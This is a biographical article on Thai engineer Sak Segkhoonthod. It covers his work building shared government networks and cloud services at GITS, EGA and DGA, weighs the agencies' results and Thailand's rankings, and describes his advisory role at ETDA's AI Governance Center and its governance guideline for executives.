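# Sak Segkhoonthod: Career in Thai Digital Government and AI Governance

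## Education and early work in government computing, to 2011

Sak Segkhoonthod is a Thai engineer who has spent most of his career building computer systems for Thai government offices to share. He earned his doctorate in Britain, worked as a network researcher in Bangkok, and later led the Electronic Government Agency (EGA), which became the Digital Government Development Agency (DGA) in 2018. He is now a senior adviser at the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a separate state body whose work includes AI governance.

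Thais normally go by their given names, even in formal writing, so he is called "Sak" or "Dr Sak" rather than "Dr Segkhoonthod". His surname has no standard spelling in the Latin alphabet. TCC Technology's *Electronic Government Agency with National Agenda* (2016), an interview with him, uses "Segkhunthod", and "Segkoonthod" and "Sekhonnthod" also appear. A search under one spelling will miss documents that use another, which matters because there are few public records of his early career.

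Most of that record consists of speaker biographies. The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience, at George Mason University in the United States, posted one for a conference, titled *Dr. Sak Segkhoonthod*. The International Institute of Communications' *Sak Segkhoonthod (Dr)* has the same text, so the two count as a single source. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, published a differently worded biography in 2017. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so even where the two versions agree, both may rely on Sak's own account.

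| Date | Post or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Doctorate from Essex; joins NECTEC, Thailand's state research centre for electronics and computing | ITU |
| 2000 | Helps to establish Government Information Technology Services (GITS), a provider of shared government computing | International Institute of Communications |
| 2005 | Becomes director of GITS | International Institute of Communications |
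| 2011 | Starts work at EGA | ITU |
| 2012 | First chief executive of EGA | International Institute of Communications |
| 2018 | EGA becomes DGA | International Institute of Communications |
| Present | Senior adviser at ETDA | International Institute of Communications |

### Why the state wanted a shared network

Thailand's first two computers arrived in 1963, one for the National Statistical Office and one for a university. Sangsuriyong (2016) writes in *Journey of e-Government in Thai Society* that for about twenty years afterwards, the country's telephone system could carry voice calls but was poor at linking computers, so an agency that wanted its offices to exchange data had to build its own network. Agencies duplicated one another's lines, and some projects failed outright, particularly those that tried to reach the whole country.

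The government first tried to control agencies' computer purchases, creating a National Computer Committee in 1984 to vet them. The committee had so many requests to check against its rules that it held agencies back, and the government abolished it in 1991. The following year it appointed a National Information Technology Committee, which set policy and encouraged agencies to computerise. The number of government servers grew by 41% between 1993 and 1995, but an agency with keen managers and enough money could get far ahead while others had very little, and agencies followed no common standard. Neither approach had given them a network they could share. Thailand has a long tradition of rule from Bangkok, but as *E-government 4.0 in Thailand* points out, centralisation has not always led the ministries to coordinate their digital work.

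The committee's secretariat studied government computing in 1998 and found that projects often ran late and missed their aims, and that some overlapped. It attributed the overlap partly to agencies having no clear IT plan and no executive in charge of IT. The cabinet had already agreed to a shared provider the year before, but the findings suggest that its diagnosis was right. DGA's *GIN* (2021) gives a similar reason for the shared network that followed: each agency had built its own, which wasted money and left information scattered. Duplication persisted despite the shared network. In a 2016 interview with TCC Technology, Sak counted 240 state-owned data centres and said that private companies ran theirs far more efficiently.

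The job of building the shared network went to the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a research centre within the National Science and Technology Development Agency (NSTDA). NSTDA is a state agency under a 1991 act but operates outside the civil-service system, according to its recruitment notice for NECTEC's director, *การรับสมัครบุคคลเพื่อคัดเลือกเป็นผู้อำนวยการศูนย์เทคโนโลยีอิเล็กทรอนิกส์และคอมพิวเตอร์แห่งชาติ* (2025). In the 1990s NECTEC was also the secretariat of the National Information Technology Committee, which the prime minister chaired, so it both researched networks and prepared national policy on them. In *National IT Projects in Thailand* (1998), Koanantakool, who worked at NECTEC, attributed its role in running national projects to its flexibility in hiring highly competitive staff. That flexibility is probably why a network for the whole government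 began in a research centre and not in a ministry.

GITS remained a unit of NSTDA until 2011, but the later agencies in Sak's career, such as EGA, were public organisations. A Thai public organisation is a state body created by royal decree to do a specific job outside the ordinary ministry structure, usually under a minister's supervision.

### Essex, NECTEC and the testbed

Both versions of Sak's biography list a 1997 doctorate in electronic systems engineering from Essex. Neither includes his first degree or his thesis, and brief searches for these and for research papers found nothing.

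He then joined NECTEC's Network Technology Laboratory as a researcher. The laboratory ran ThaiSarn, the network that connected Thai universities to the internet. ThaiSarn's international link grew from 9,600 bits per second in 1991 to 4 megabits per second by 1996, but demand kept exceeding its capacity.

According to the ITU, Sak's responsibilities there included the Information Superhighway Testbed. NECTEC ran this government-funded broadband trial with the two state telecommunications companies, universities and equipment makers. It used asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), which splits all traffic into small cells of equal size so that voice, video and data can share one fast line. The partners wanted to find out whether a high-speed national network was feasible, and they tried out distance learning, multimedia and virtual reality on the testbed.

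Sak probably joined or inherited the testbed project when it was more than a year old. A page from NECTEC (1995), last updated in December of that year, already lists the testbed as one of three organisations that had grown out of the Network Technology Laboratory. The ITU biography does not describe what he did on it, but the experience would have been useful because Koanantakool expected the government network to have a backbone of 155 to 620 megabits per second, the same range he gave for the next generation of ThaiSarn, which was to run on ATM.

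### How the Government Information Network works

Without the Government Information Network (GINet in the early documents, GIN later), a department with a head office in Bangkok and branches in the provinces would have to lease a long-distance line to every branch. Koanantakool (2000), in *Thailand Information Technology Environment 2000*, a speech to a business audience in Singapore, described what GITS offered instead. The head office takes one large link to the network, and GITS runs a backbone of trunk lines from Bangkok to a connection point in each province it covers. Each branch dials in to a connection point, and its data travels over the backbone to head office. Because departments share the trunk lines, GITS also provides a virtual private network to keep each department's traffic separate.

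The saving comes from needing fewer long-distance lines. If ten departments each had an office in the same twenty provinces, they would need 200 long-distance lines on separate networks. On a shared network, they would need twenty trunk lines and ten head-office links, plus a dial-up connection for each branch. But each trunk line must have enough capacity for all the branches in its province. GITS began with 128 kilobits per second to each province and promised an immediate upgrade to 2 megabits wherever an area needed it. A good modem of the period could reach about 56 kilobits per second, so three busy branches could have filled the original line.

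By May 2000 GITS also offered departments on its network a government directory, a daily news clipping service and secure email. The email depended on public-key infrastructure, in which each official signs messages with a private key and a certification authority certifies that the matching public key belongs to that official. GITS had set up a pilot authority for its own staff and its customers' staff.

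Agencies on the network can also exchange data, which may matter more in the long run. DGA gives the examples of the finance ministry's electronic financial management system and the Department of Provincial Administration's civil registration database. An office that can consult the civil register over the network has less reason to maintain its own list of citizens. This only works if the network is dependable, and DGA now provides backup circuits and round-the-clock support. It promises agencies 99.5% availability, which would allow about 44 hours of outage a year.

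Koanantakool described GITS as a contract manager that would procure the backbone and network management for government bodies. It would also write standards so that ministries could read one another's data, advise agencies on their systems, and support common software for tasks that every office has to do, such as budgeting and procurement.

### Did GITS begin in 1997 or 2000?

Sak's biographies and the official history appear to differ on when Government Information Technology Services (GITS) began. According to the International Institute of Communications, he "played a key role in establishing" GITS in 2000. But the account in DGA's *Background* (2025) begins on 21 May 1997, when the cabinet approved the GITS project and authorised work on the network.

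The cabinet approved a plan and a budget. Sangsuriyong writes that the National Information Technology Committee had made the proposal based on a feasibility study by the Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy research body. According to Koanantakool, the cabinet approved about 4.2 billion baht that month for the government network, a park for software companies and the ThaiSarn upgrade. He does not give the government network's share. The prime minister was evidently keen, and said on television that he would stop building roads for a day or two to pay for it.

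GITS did not exist yet when Koanantakool wrote that a quasi-government unit of that name "will be established". His page gives March 1998 as its update date, but much of the text clearly dates from mid-1997, so it is good evidence only for the first months after the cabinet's decision.

Under the ambitious timetable, work would start in October 1997, reach ten major provinces within six months and all 76 by the spring of 1999, and extend to every district in the third year. In April 2000 the network was available in only 20 provinces. In a speech that May, Koanantakool called 2000 "the real beginning" of the service and said it was in a test period of about six months, with a few agencies as customers. Its opening capacity of 128 kilobits per second was less than a thousandth of the capacity originally planned for the slowest backbone.

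He did not explain the delay. The baht collapsed in July 1997, about six weeks after the cabinet's approval, and the financial crisis that followed may well have caused the delay, but this is a guess.

The dates 1997 and 2000 are consistent, because the cabinet authorised GITS and its network in 1997 and the service started in 2000. Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Consolidating and expanding e-governance in Thailand* gives the same sequence, in which a 1997 NECTEC project led to the creation of GITS. The date when GITS first had its own office and staff is less clear, and could be any time between 1997 and 2000.

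Sak's "key role" is harder to check. He received his doctorate in the same year as the cabinet's decision, and the proposal was based on work by the committee and the research institute, so the idea was probably not his. The claim makes more sense if it refers to getting the service running. The ITU biography supports this reading. It lists GITS among the projects he was responsible for at NECTEC and says he was in charge of setting up infrastructure such as the network. But Koanantakool's account of the launch names nobody at GITS, so the biographies are the only evidence of Sak's part in it.

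### Director of GITS, 2005 to 2011

There is even less information about his years as director. The biographies give the year of his appointment, 2005, and the ITU's general description of his duties, but no projects or results specific to this period. Southeast Asia Infrastructure reports that GITS began by connecting agencies and later took on consultancy. Consultancy was already in the 1997 plan, so GITS was probably catching up with its original remit.

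By 2011, GITS was no longer the only body with plans for the network. *ONLINE ELECTRONIC SERVICES* (2011), a January blog post that appears to reproduce a news story, reports that the information and communication technology (ICT) ministry intended to connect about 1,004 government offices by December. GITS still belonged to NSTDA, under the science ministry. The post also quotes Sak, as director of GITS, on the cabinet's recent approval of a new public organisation under the ICT ministry. This organisation, EGA, was established on 21 February 2011 and, according to DGA, took over both the work of GITS and the ICT ministry's e-government duties.

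## Leading the Electronic Government Agency and its successor, from 2011

In January 2011 Sak told reporters that GITS would soon change its name to the e-Government Agency (EGA), according to *ONLINE ELECTRONIC SERVICES*. He evidently saw the new body as GITS under a different ministry, which would explain why the ITU dates his work at EGA from 2011. The International Institute of Communications lists him as EGA's first chief executive in 2012, which fits the official launch date of 18 January 2012 in EGA's *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012). The report also records a visit on 14 March by executives from Google, Microsoft, Cisco and other foreign companies, who met Sak as EGA's director.

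EGA's launch statement, *EGA announced a new "Smart Government"* (2015), calls him President and CEO, the English title for the same post. The page is dated 2015, but its text refers to the first half of 2012 as still to come, so he was in charge by about the time of the launch. He may also have run the agency for part of 2011, but neither an appointment order nor a renewal is easy to find.

At the launch, EGA promised to save the government at least a billion baht a year. Within four years, offices were to stop asking citizens for copies of their identity cards and house registrations. Agencies would exchange documents electronically and pay for computing as they used it. These targets are a better test of Sak's leadership than most of the figures he gave later, because EGA set them in advance.

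In a February 2017 interview with Dean Koh, *Origins, Strategies and Developments of the Electronic Government Agency (EGA), Thailand* (2017), he summed up the agency's work and the results of its 2012 to 2015 strategy under three headings. "Sharing" meant common infrastructure for government offices, "delivery" meant better services for the public, and "transformation" meant standards and training. But his slides from March 2015 list four strategies for the same period, called transformation, connecting, collaboration and readiness. The three headings are probably a later way of explaining the work rather than EGA's original plan.

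### Sharing: the network and the cloud

EGA inherited much of its infrastructure from the ICT ministry. In its first fiscal year, according to its annual report, it took over a network with 1,038 connected agencies, a government email service and a system for exchanging official letters. A year later the network had 1,199 agencies, slightly above the target of 1,150. Sak told Koh that the number had reached 3,352 by 30 September 2015. If these figures are comparable, the network roughly tripled in three or four years.

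Many of the "agencies" counted were branch offices. The Thai government had only 302 departments when EGA surveyed them in 2017, so most of the 3,352 must have been local or subordinate offices. The count was also imprecise. The annual report's list of connected agencies by ministry, which includes 319 for the interior ministry, adds up to 1,212, not 1,199. In April 2012, between the two yearly counts, The Nation's *e-Government Agency aims to link state bodies* (2012) reported 160 organisations on the network. The newspaper may have counted only parent bodies, but it also gave the year's target as 1,150, which only makes sense if branches are included.

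Some connected offices may have made little use of the network. In 2012 only 16 organisations consulted the civil register through it. The email service, MailGoThai, had 142,438 accounts when EGA took it over, and EGA hoped officials would use it instead of foreign webmail. Sak's 2015 slides include log-in figures for the ten busiest email domains. At one of these, the domain of the public health ministry's central office, 13,834 accounts averaged about 0.01 log-ins a day each, or three to four a year. The count may omit officials who read their mail in a separate program, but many of the accounts were probably idle.

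EGA's main addition was the Government Cloud, which let agencies rent virtual servers. EGA ran the physical machines, kept backups and watched for attacks, so small offices didn't have to buy and maintain equipment. It could also run many offices' systems on the same hardware, which was the likely source of savings. The standard package in 2015 had two virtual processors, 4 gigabytes of memory and 200 gigabytes of storage, and agencies could ask for more.

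Ten organisations tried the cloud in early 2012. In an EGA press release (2014), Sak said that it supported over 400 systems and that he expected a thousand the following year. His slides show 388 for January 2015, so either some systems had left or EGA had changed how it counted them. By September 2015 there were 750, nearly double the January figure but still a quarter short of his forecast.

The number of systems is also a poor guide to their importance, because agencies began by using the cloud for backups, websites and trials. Sak expected them to move more critical systems later. He estimated that the cloud would cut government IT spending by about 300 million baht, which equals the cloud's budget for its second year. If the estimate leaves out the cost of running the service, the government would roughly break even. He expected the budget to reach 600 to 700 million baht in later years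 and the savings to grow with it.

EGA also offered software over the network, with very uneven uptake. By December 2014, 607 agencies used its web conferencing. Officials in the three southern border provinces met their governors by video, and the juvenile justice department used the service for family visits. Only eight agencies used EGA's shared system for handling official documents. An office can hold video meetings without changing much else, but an electronic document system changes how it drafts, approves and files every letter. Some agencies had their own document systems, which EGA could link, so more than eight had gone electronic. Eight still looks low for an agency that had promised electronic documents throughout government by about 2016.

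### Delivery: GovChannel, open data and GovSpending

EGA launched GovChannel on 16 November 2015 as a single point of access to government for the public. It consisted of a website, mobile applications and kiosks. By early 2017 the website brought together six others, which Sak described to Koh:

- info.go.th, with every agency's instructions for obtaining its licences and services
- egov.go.th, a directory of digital services
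- apps.go.th, a catalogue of government mobile applications
- data.go.th, for open government data
- Biz Portal, for people starting a business
- GovSpending, for tracking public spending

Most of these help people find a service that another agency provides. Biz Portal went further by letting entrepreneurs register a company, register as an employer and submit work rules to the labour authorities. Without it, they would have dealt with the Department of Business Development, the Social Security Office and the Department of Labour Protection and Welfare separately. EGA then began adding utilities so that new firms could request water and electricity there too. Each addition required another agency to integrate its forms and data, and in February 2017 the tax authority had not yet joined.

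The kiosks were for people who could not afford a smartphone or internet access. Users inserted an identity card to check health insurance, social security or other benefits. The locations Sak named to TCC Technology in January 2016 were shopping centres in and around Bangkok, an odd choice for reaching this group, but he planned to install kiosks across the country.

Open data means publishing an agency's original records in a form that computers can process, so that outsiders can analyse them or build services on them. On 30 January 2017 data.go.th had 893 datasets from more than a hundred agencies, an average of fewer than nine each. Sak wanted to concentrate on data of high value to businesses and civil society, which suggests that the total was not his main concern. Supot Tiarawut, who later ran DGA, said in GovInsider's *Thailand’s strategy for digital transformation* that most agencies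 were unaware of what data they had. This lack of knowledge also limited the supply of datasets.

GovSpending, launched in April 2016, used open data to let anyone look up what the state was spending on a project. EGA made its charts from government purchase records that the finance ministry's Comptroller General's Department compiles and publishes on data.go.th. Sak intended to add agencies' budget requests, so that people could compare them with actual spending, and to let users report suspected corruption to the anti-corruption authorities. He did not say how many people used the site or whether it had exposed any wrongdoing.

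### Transformation: training officials

Sak thought the other two strategies would not last unless officials learned to work differently. The prime minister opened EGA's Thailand Digital Government Academy on 29 July 2016 to train them. The academy worked with universities on its courses, and EGA worked with the civil service commission and the professional qualification institute to decide which digital skills each kind of job required. Sak signed an agreement with those two bodies in March 2017, according to The Nation's *EGA signs MoU for development of ‘digital government’ skills* (2017).

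He told Koh that EGA had trained 6,787 officials, including 1,585 in fiscal year 2015. He gave the total as an outcome of the strategy for 2012 to 2015, so most or all of this training probably took place before the academy opened. The total does not measure whether the officials' offices changed afterwards.

EGA also drafted a national digital government plan for 2017 to 2021, covering 26 areas of government from tax and procurement to health and disaster response. In February 2017 Sak hoped to take it to the cabinet as soon as possible. It was still a draft seven months later, in his slides *Digital Government and Digital Public Services* (2017).

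### What EGA's own survey found

No outside audit of these figures appears to be public. The best check on them is EGA's own 2017 survey of government offices, which 1,453 of 1,746 offices answered. Sak presented the results that December in a talk on the Thai state's readiness for digital government. Departments scored 57.8, apparently out of 100, and provincial offices scored 34.4. Departments scored highest on secure and efficient infrastructure (67.0), the area where EGA had done most. Provincial offices scored lowest on public services (31.0).

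Departments were still asking members of the public for an average of five pages of photocopies each time, and provincial offices for four. EGA had promised in 2012 to end requests for copies of identity cards and house registrations within four years, but it missed that target. Some of the photocopied pages may have been other documents, but Sak confirmed that the work was unfinished in the second part of the 2017 OpenGov interview, *The Role of the Electronic Government Agency (EGA) in the Smart Thailand*. He was then trying to remove the need for copies from some services at three ministries.

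The gap between departments and provincial offices also limits what the network figures show. EGA could connect a provincial office fairly quickly, but the office still needed staff and redesigned services before local people would see any benefit.

### Thailand's place in the rankings

The United Nations ranks its member states every two years in its E-Government Survey. The survey's main index averages scores for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital (mostly education). Thailand fell from 92nd in 2012 to 102nd in 2014, while Sak ran EGA. The table gives each component's contribution to the overall score, using figures from his March 2015 slides.

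| Component | 2012 rank | 2014 rank | 2012 contribution | 2014 contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | 67 | 76 | 0.1699 | 0.1470 |
| Telecommunications | 103 | 107 | 0.0787 | 0.0948 |
| Human capital | 104 | 118 | 0.2606 | 0.2213 |
| Overall | 92 | 102 | 0.5093 | 0.4631 |

Human capital accounts for most of the fall, and EGA had no control over schools. A country's level of education also rarely drops by 15% in two years, so the cause is more likely a change in the UN's data or method than a change in Thailand. The score for online services, which are closer to EGA's work, fell too, but ministries run most of the services the UN assesses, and EGA had been operating for only two or three years. Thailand's ranking had also started falling well before EGA existed, from a high of 46th in 2005.

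Ranks are harder still to interpret because they are relative. Thailand's score for e-participation, a separate UN measure of how governments involve citizens online, rose from 0.3158 to 0.5490 between 2012 and 2014, but its rank fell from 48th to 54th because other countries improved faster. Six of the other ten countries in Southeast Asia also fell in the main index in 2014.

Thailand then recovered to 77th in the UN's 2016 survey, 73rd in 2018 and 57th in 2020. Sak may have contributed to the recovery, since some of EGA's projects would have taken years to have an effect. But Supot, who had every reason to praise the agency he now led, told GovInsider that the 2020 jump may have come from wider access to mobile phones and broadband. In judging one agency's head, I would give the rise about as little weight as the earlier fall, because the ranking cannot separate EGA's work from that of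 the ministries, the telephone companies and the schools. I would give the component for online services slightly more weight.

Sak's 2017 talk also covered a ranking of 65 countries by Waseda University in Japan and the International Academy of CIO (IAC), a professional association. He was a vice-president of IAC, according to its notice *Dr. Sak Segkhoonthod Leading New Thailand Digital Government Development Agency*, so the ranking is not a fully independent measure of his work.

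The state still treated rankings as goals. Sak's slides from April 2018, which draw on a national reform report, include a target of rising ten places in every ranking, including indices of corruption and open data.

### The case for persuasion

Sak named four obstacles in his interview with OpenGov. EGA was responsible for digital government but depended on the cooperation of other agencies. Laws could prevent agencies from linking their systems or sharing data, and amending them was slow. Technology changed quickly, and he was wary of trends that would soon pass or would not work with existing systems. He thought the greatest obstacle was the culture of officials and the way they worked.

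He accepted that seeking agencies' cooperation could slow things down, but thought that agencies would work with EGA wholeheartedly once convinced. "It may be better than only exercising authority to force them," he said. He therefore spent much of his time building relationships with the heads of other agencies and lecturing officials. He also tried to set an example by using EGA's own email and chat services with his staff.

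There are good reasons for this. An agency under orders can connect to the network and then never use it, or publish a few useless datasets to meet a quota. Shared services also need the agency's staff to explain how its work is done, and staff who resent the project are unlikely to do this well. EGA's web conferencing spread to hundreds of agencies, presumably because they found it useful.

Persuasion works poorly when one agency takes on the work and risk of sharing data while others benefit. A land office that opens its records to a bank regulator has to do extra work and may be blamed for a leak, while its own customers may see no difference. Supot told GovInsider that an agreement to exchange data could take six months to implement, which would seriously slow a government with hundreds of departments.

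Sak did not rely on persuasion alone. In 2014 EGA was negotiating with the Bureau of the Budget so that agencies would have money to move to the cloud instead of buying new servers, and he expected this to move all their non-critical systems there. A 2015 law required agencies to produce the licensing instructions on info.go.th. Thailand later passed a Digital Government Act, which requires agencies to open their data unless this would threaten privacy or national security. His argument was sound for changing how officials work, but the later law suggests that the government found it insufficient for data sharing.

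### The 2018 decree and his departure

A royal decree in May 2018 turned EGA into DGA, gave it broader responsibilities and moved it under the Office of the Prime Minister, according to IAC. EGA had belonged to the ministry in charge of ICT. An agency under the prime minister's office is better placed than one under a single ministry to settle disputes between ministries, although the move did not in itself let DGA give them orders. The decree also led to new rules for choosing the chair and expert members of DGA's board, published in the *Royal Gazette* of 6 July 2018.

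Sak stayed on as President and CEO and launched a two-year plan. IAC lists five parts of it:

- a government data exchange
- one-stop services
- a government data centre
- open government data
- unified government communication

Little of this was new, since EGA had made a government data centre a priority in 2012 and already ran an open data site and email and chat services. The data exchange was the most important part, because the other parts would save citizens little trouble if offices still could not look up one another's records.

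That part was not finished on time. In 2020 GovInsider reported that DGA was still planning an exchange platform to replace the slow individual agreements between agencies. That March, a committee under a deputy prime minister approved a draft plan for 2020 to 2022, according to a Royal Thai Government press release (2020). The release also described a standard for open government data as nearly ready to issue, some years after EGA had begun publishing the data.

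By then Sak had probably left, but the date is uncertain. According to IAC's notice, he was in charge after the May 2018 decree, so he led the two agencies for at least six years. Supot was President and CEO by the time of the COVID-19 lockdowns, when he spoke to The Story Thailand for *COVID-19 a catalyst for government-sector reform*. He had been chief transformation officer at Chulalongkorn University, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Supot Tiarawut (Dr)*, which gives no starting date. He is the next permanent head on record, though someone else may have filled the post briefly in between.

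## Senior adviser at ETDA, the AI Governance Clinic, and honours

After leaving DGA, Sak worked at the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which has a different role from the agencies he had run. DGA serves government offices, whereas ETDA, according to FST Media, promotes electronic transactions and a secure environment for online business, so it deals with companies and consumers as well as the state. It is also a public organisation dating from 2011, but it is under the digital ministry, not the prime minister's office.

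ETDA's 2023 press slides divide its work into digital infrastructure, governance of digital services, adoption of technology, and skills. As a regulator, ETDA requires digital platforms to verify sellers' identities, monitor risks and respond to complaints, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Rules in Action*. ETDA also drafts law, and in May 2026 it sought public comment on a draft Electronic Transactions Act, which *Thailand Set to Overhaul Its E-Transactions Framework* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes as a redraft of the entire act.

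ETDA has had no comparable law to enforce for AI and has relied on guidelines, training and advice. Sak therefore had to persuade organisations that were free to refuse, much as he had at EGA.

### When he joined, and whether he is still there

GFTN's *2025 Speakers* (2025) dates Supot Tiarawut's time as head of DGA from 2019, so Sak had left that post by the end of 2019. The earliest dated reference to Sak at ETDA is in a NECTEC (2022) announcement, which calls him an ETDA Senior Advisor in November 2022. He could have joined at any time between those dates. His biographies give the fuller title of Senior Advisor (Digital Transformation) but no starting date, and they mention no other job after DGA.

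It is also unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026. The last dated reference is from 28 June 2025, when *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) quoted him as senior advisor at ETDA. The biographies describe the post as current but are undated. There is no sign that he left, but agencies seldom announce an adviser's departure.

### The AI Governance Clinic

ETDA launched the AI Governance Clinic (AIGC) on 8 November 2022, shortly after the cabinet approved a national AI plan for 2022 to 2027. The clinic started with medicine. OpenGov Asia reports that at the launch ETDA signed an agreement with two health ministry departments and NECTEC, where Sak had begun his career, to develop a framework for governing AI in Thai healthcare. Sak was on the programme to lecture on why Thailand needed AI governance and then to moderate a panel on AI in medicine.

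ChatGPT came out three weeks later. The centre has since received many inquiries from organisations about whether they can use such tools legally and ethically, according to the Bangkok Post's *Ins and outs of AI governance*. ETDA lists the centre's tasks as developing a governance framework, giving advice, sharing knowledge and building a network of experts.

By September 2023 the centre had an agreement with Mahidol University and was preparing to bring together more than 33 partners from healthcare, finance and government to discuss how to put its guidelines into practice (OpenGov Asia, *Thailand's AI Governance Transformation*, 2023). The centre has also trained staff at SCG, a large industrial group, and at the insurer Thai Life.

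*AI Governance Center* (2025), an entry that Thailand's national contact point supplied to the OECD's database of AI policies, reports that the centre reached over 20,000 participants in 2024. This total combines training programmes with "knowledge sharing", so many participants may have attended only a single talk.

The AI Governance Clinic was renamed the AI Governance Center, keeping the same initials. The date of the change is hard to establish because both names were in use in late 2024. The Bangkok Post used "Centre" in its article on inquiries and "Clinic" in *Thailand in drive to promote AI ethics* (2024). ETDA now uses "AI Governance Center" on its own page.

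The centre has two groups of experts. The International Policy Advisory Panel recommends what the centre should develop and publish, and helps with training and contacts abroad. Seven of its nine members, including Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich, work at foreign institutions, and the other two are Thai. The expert fellows do more of the regular work. They carry out and publish research, develop courses and advise organisations. An earlier version of ETDA's page lists 11 fellows, and the later one lists 21, including lawyers, engineers, doctors and company founders.

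### Adviser, fellow and head

Sak comes first on both lists of fellows and is the only one whose stated affiliation is ETDA. He therefore had two roles, as an adviser to the agency and as one of the experts at its centre. News reports often merge the two roles. For example, *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush* (Yoo, 2024) calls him a senior advisor at the AI Governance Center.

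Neither role made Sak head of the centre. In late 2024, the Bangkok Post described Rojana Lamlert as the centre's adviser and team leader in an article that also quoted Sak as senior adviser. *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026), an ETDA press release published by Thailand4 in June 2026, calls her the centre's director. It is unclear who ran the centre in its first two years, and Sak's prominence at the launch is not enough to show that he did.

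### From AIGC to AIGPC

ETDA is turning the centre into the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), a change it has announced more than once. ETDA's *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional AI Ethics Leader* (2025) uses "Official Launch of AIGPC" in its headline for an event at a UNESCO forum in Bangkok in June 2025. A year later, ETDA's chief executive, Chaichana Mitrpant, announced that the AIGC would become the AIGPC, according to GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies*. The 2025 event probably launched the name and the plan, with the reorganisation still to come. In November 2026, PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) described the AIGPC as a body ETDA had already set up.

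Much of the centre's work is the same. PostToday lists its four tasks as developing guidelines and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training people, and advising organisations, of which monitoring is the clearest addition to the old list. ETDA also wants the centre to work with each organisation for longer, from checking whether it is ready for AI to monitoring the system once it is in use. This would take far more staff time than a lecture, which may be why ETDA is training others to teach. It plans to expand a programme that began with 40 trainers to reach 3,000 executives by 2027.

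ETDA also wants the AIGPC to help neighbouring countries and to become a UNESCO Category 2 centre, an institute that works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. ETDA expects the feasibility studies and UNESCO's evaluation to continue until early 2028.

### The guideline for executives

The centre's best-known product is probably the AI Governance Guideline for Executives, which it published in 2023. The cabinet had approved AI ethics principles in 2021, but few organisations had put them into practice, according to the OECD database entry *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025). The guideline was meant to turn principles such as fairness and reliability into steps that managers could follow. ETDA's English slides, *Thailand's AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, divide these steps into structure, strategy and operation.

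Suppose a hospital wants to use software that looks for eye disease in retinal scans. Under "structure", it would first set up an AI governance council. The council needs a senior executive with the authority to commit resources, and people from the legal or compliance, technical and business teams. The hospital could add an outside specialist or regulator, or give the council's work to an existing ethics board. The council sets policy, monitors whether the system performs well and stays within the rules, and periodically evaluates the whole arrangement. The hospital also decides who will do the daily work, such as preparing data and testing models, and trains staff for their roles.

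Under "strategy", the hospital works out where AI would be useful and ranks the possible uses by importance and readiness. It then plans the data it will need, draws up a schedule and builds a prototype. It also has to assess risks such as cyberattacks, poor data and unfair results, and keep them within its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The slides refer to the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, for detailed methods.

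The hospital must also decide how much control to leave to people. The slides give three levels:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People make every decision; AI only advises | Helping doctors to diagnose disease |
| Human-over-the-loop | AI can decide, but people can intervene or stop it | Inspecting products for defects |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI decides, and people cannot intervene | Chatbots and product recommendations |

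The choice depends on the risk, how severe the harm could be, whether the organisation could put it right, and whether a person could realistically step in. The eye software clearly belongs in the first group, since a missed disease could cause a patient to lose their sight. The chatbot example is less convincing. A chatbot that recommends shoes can do little damage, but one that tells patients whether to see a doctor could do a lot and would need human supervision under the guideline's criteria.

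"Operation" covers the system's whole life, from design and data preparation through deployment and monitoring to retirement, with the council overseeing each stage. As part of operation, the hospital would also tell patients when it was using AI and explain what the software can and cannot do. It would give them a way to report errors and, where possible, to stop the AI functions.

This is sensible advice, and a small organisation can adapt it cheaply. Its main weakness is that each organisation chooses its own risk appetite, even though its patients or customers may be the ones harmed. The slides set no upper limit on risk and require no outside inspection. A hospital already answers to medical regulators, but a company in a less regulated business could follow every step and still accept risks that its customers would reject.

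Adoption has been gradual. In a 2024 survey that Sak cited to the Bangkok Post, 16.5% of Thai organisations had integrated AI ethics into their operations and 43.7% were beginning to consider how to do so. The survey measured more than use of the guideline, so it gives only a rough idea of the centre's progress.

The guideline's legal status has changed more slowly than the government expected. The Bangkok Post reported in late 2024 that all government agencies would have to follow Thailand's AI ethics standards from 2025. But the OECD entry, last updated in December 2025, still lists the guideline as non-binding. In June 2026 Chaichana was awaiting approval to make AI governance guidelines mandatory for state agencies. The framework still had the same three parts when PostToday described it in November 2026.

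Sak probably had some influence on the guideline. OpenGov Asia's *Thailand Transforming Governance with AI* reports that he (spelled "Dr Sak Sekkhuntod") attended a 2023 meeting where Gasser and the fellows discussed the centre's draft framework. But the English slides credit only the "AIGC team" and the OECD entry names ETDA as the responsible organisation, so neither supports calling him the guideline's author.

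### The agreement in Gwangju

Sak also represented the centre abroad, speaking at AICON Gwangju 2024, a conference in South Korea that ran from 30 October to 1 November, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Present and Future Explored... 'AICON Gwangju' Opens* (2024). He told Yoo that while there he signed an agreement to increase exchanges between Thailand and South Korea. The other signatory was the Artificial Intelligence Industry Cluster Agency (AICA), a government-backed body that develops South Korea's AI industry.

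ETDA's page confirms that the centre signed a memorandum of understanding with AICA at the conference but does not name the signatory. The claim that Sak signed it himself rests on his own account, which there is no particular reason to doubt. Neither the text of the memorandum nor any report of its results appears to be public.

### Professional offices and honours

Outside his government posts, Sak has held two professional offices. The better documented is his vice-presidency of the International Academy of CIO (chief information officers, who manage an organisation's computing), because the academy itself called him vice-president in a 2018 notice. The notice does not include the dates of his term.

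The other office was with the ASEAN CIO Association, where he "served as the lead on digital transformation" as an adviser, according to his International Institute of Communications biography. The biography gives no dates, and confirmation from the association itself is hard to find.

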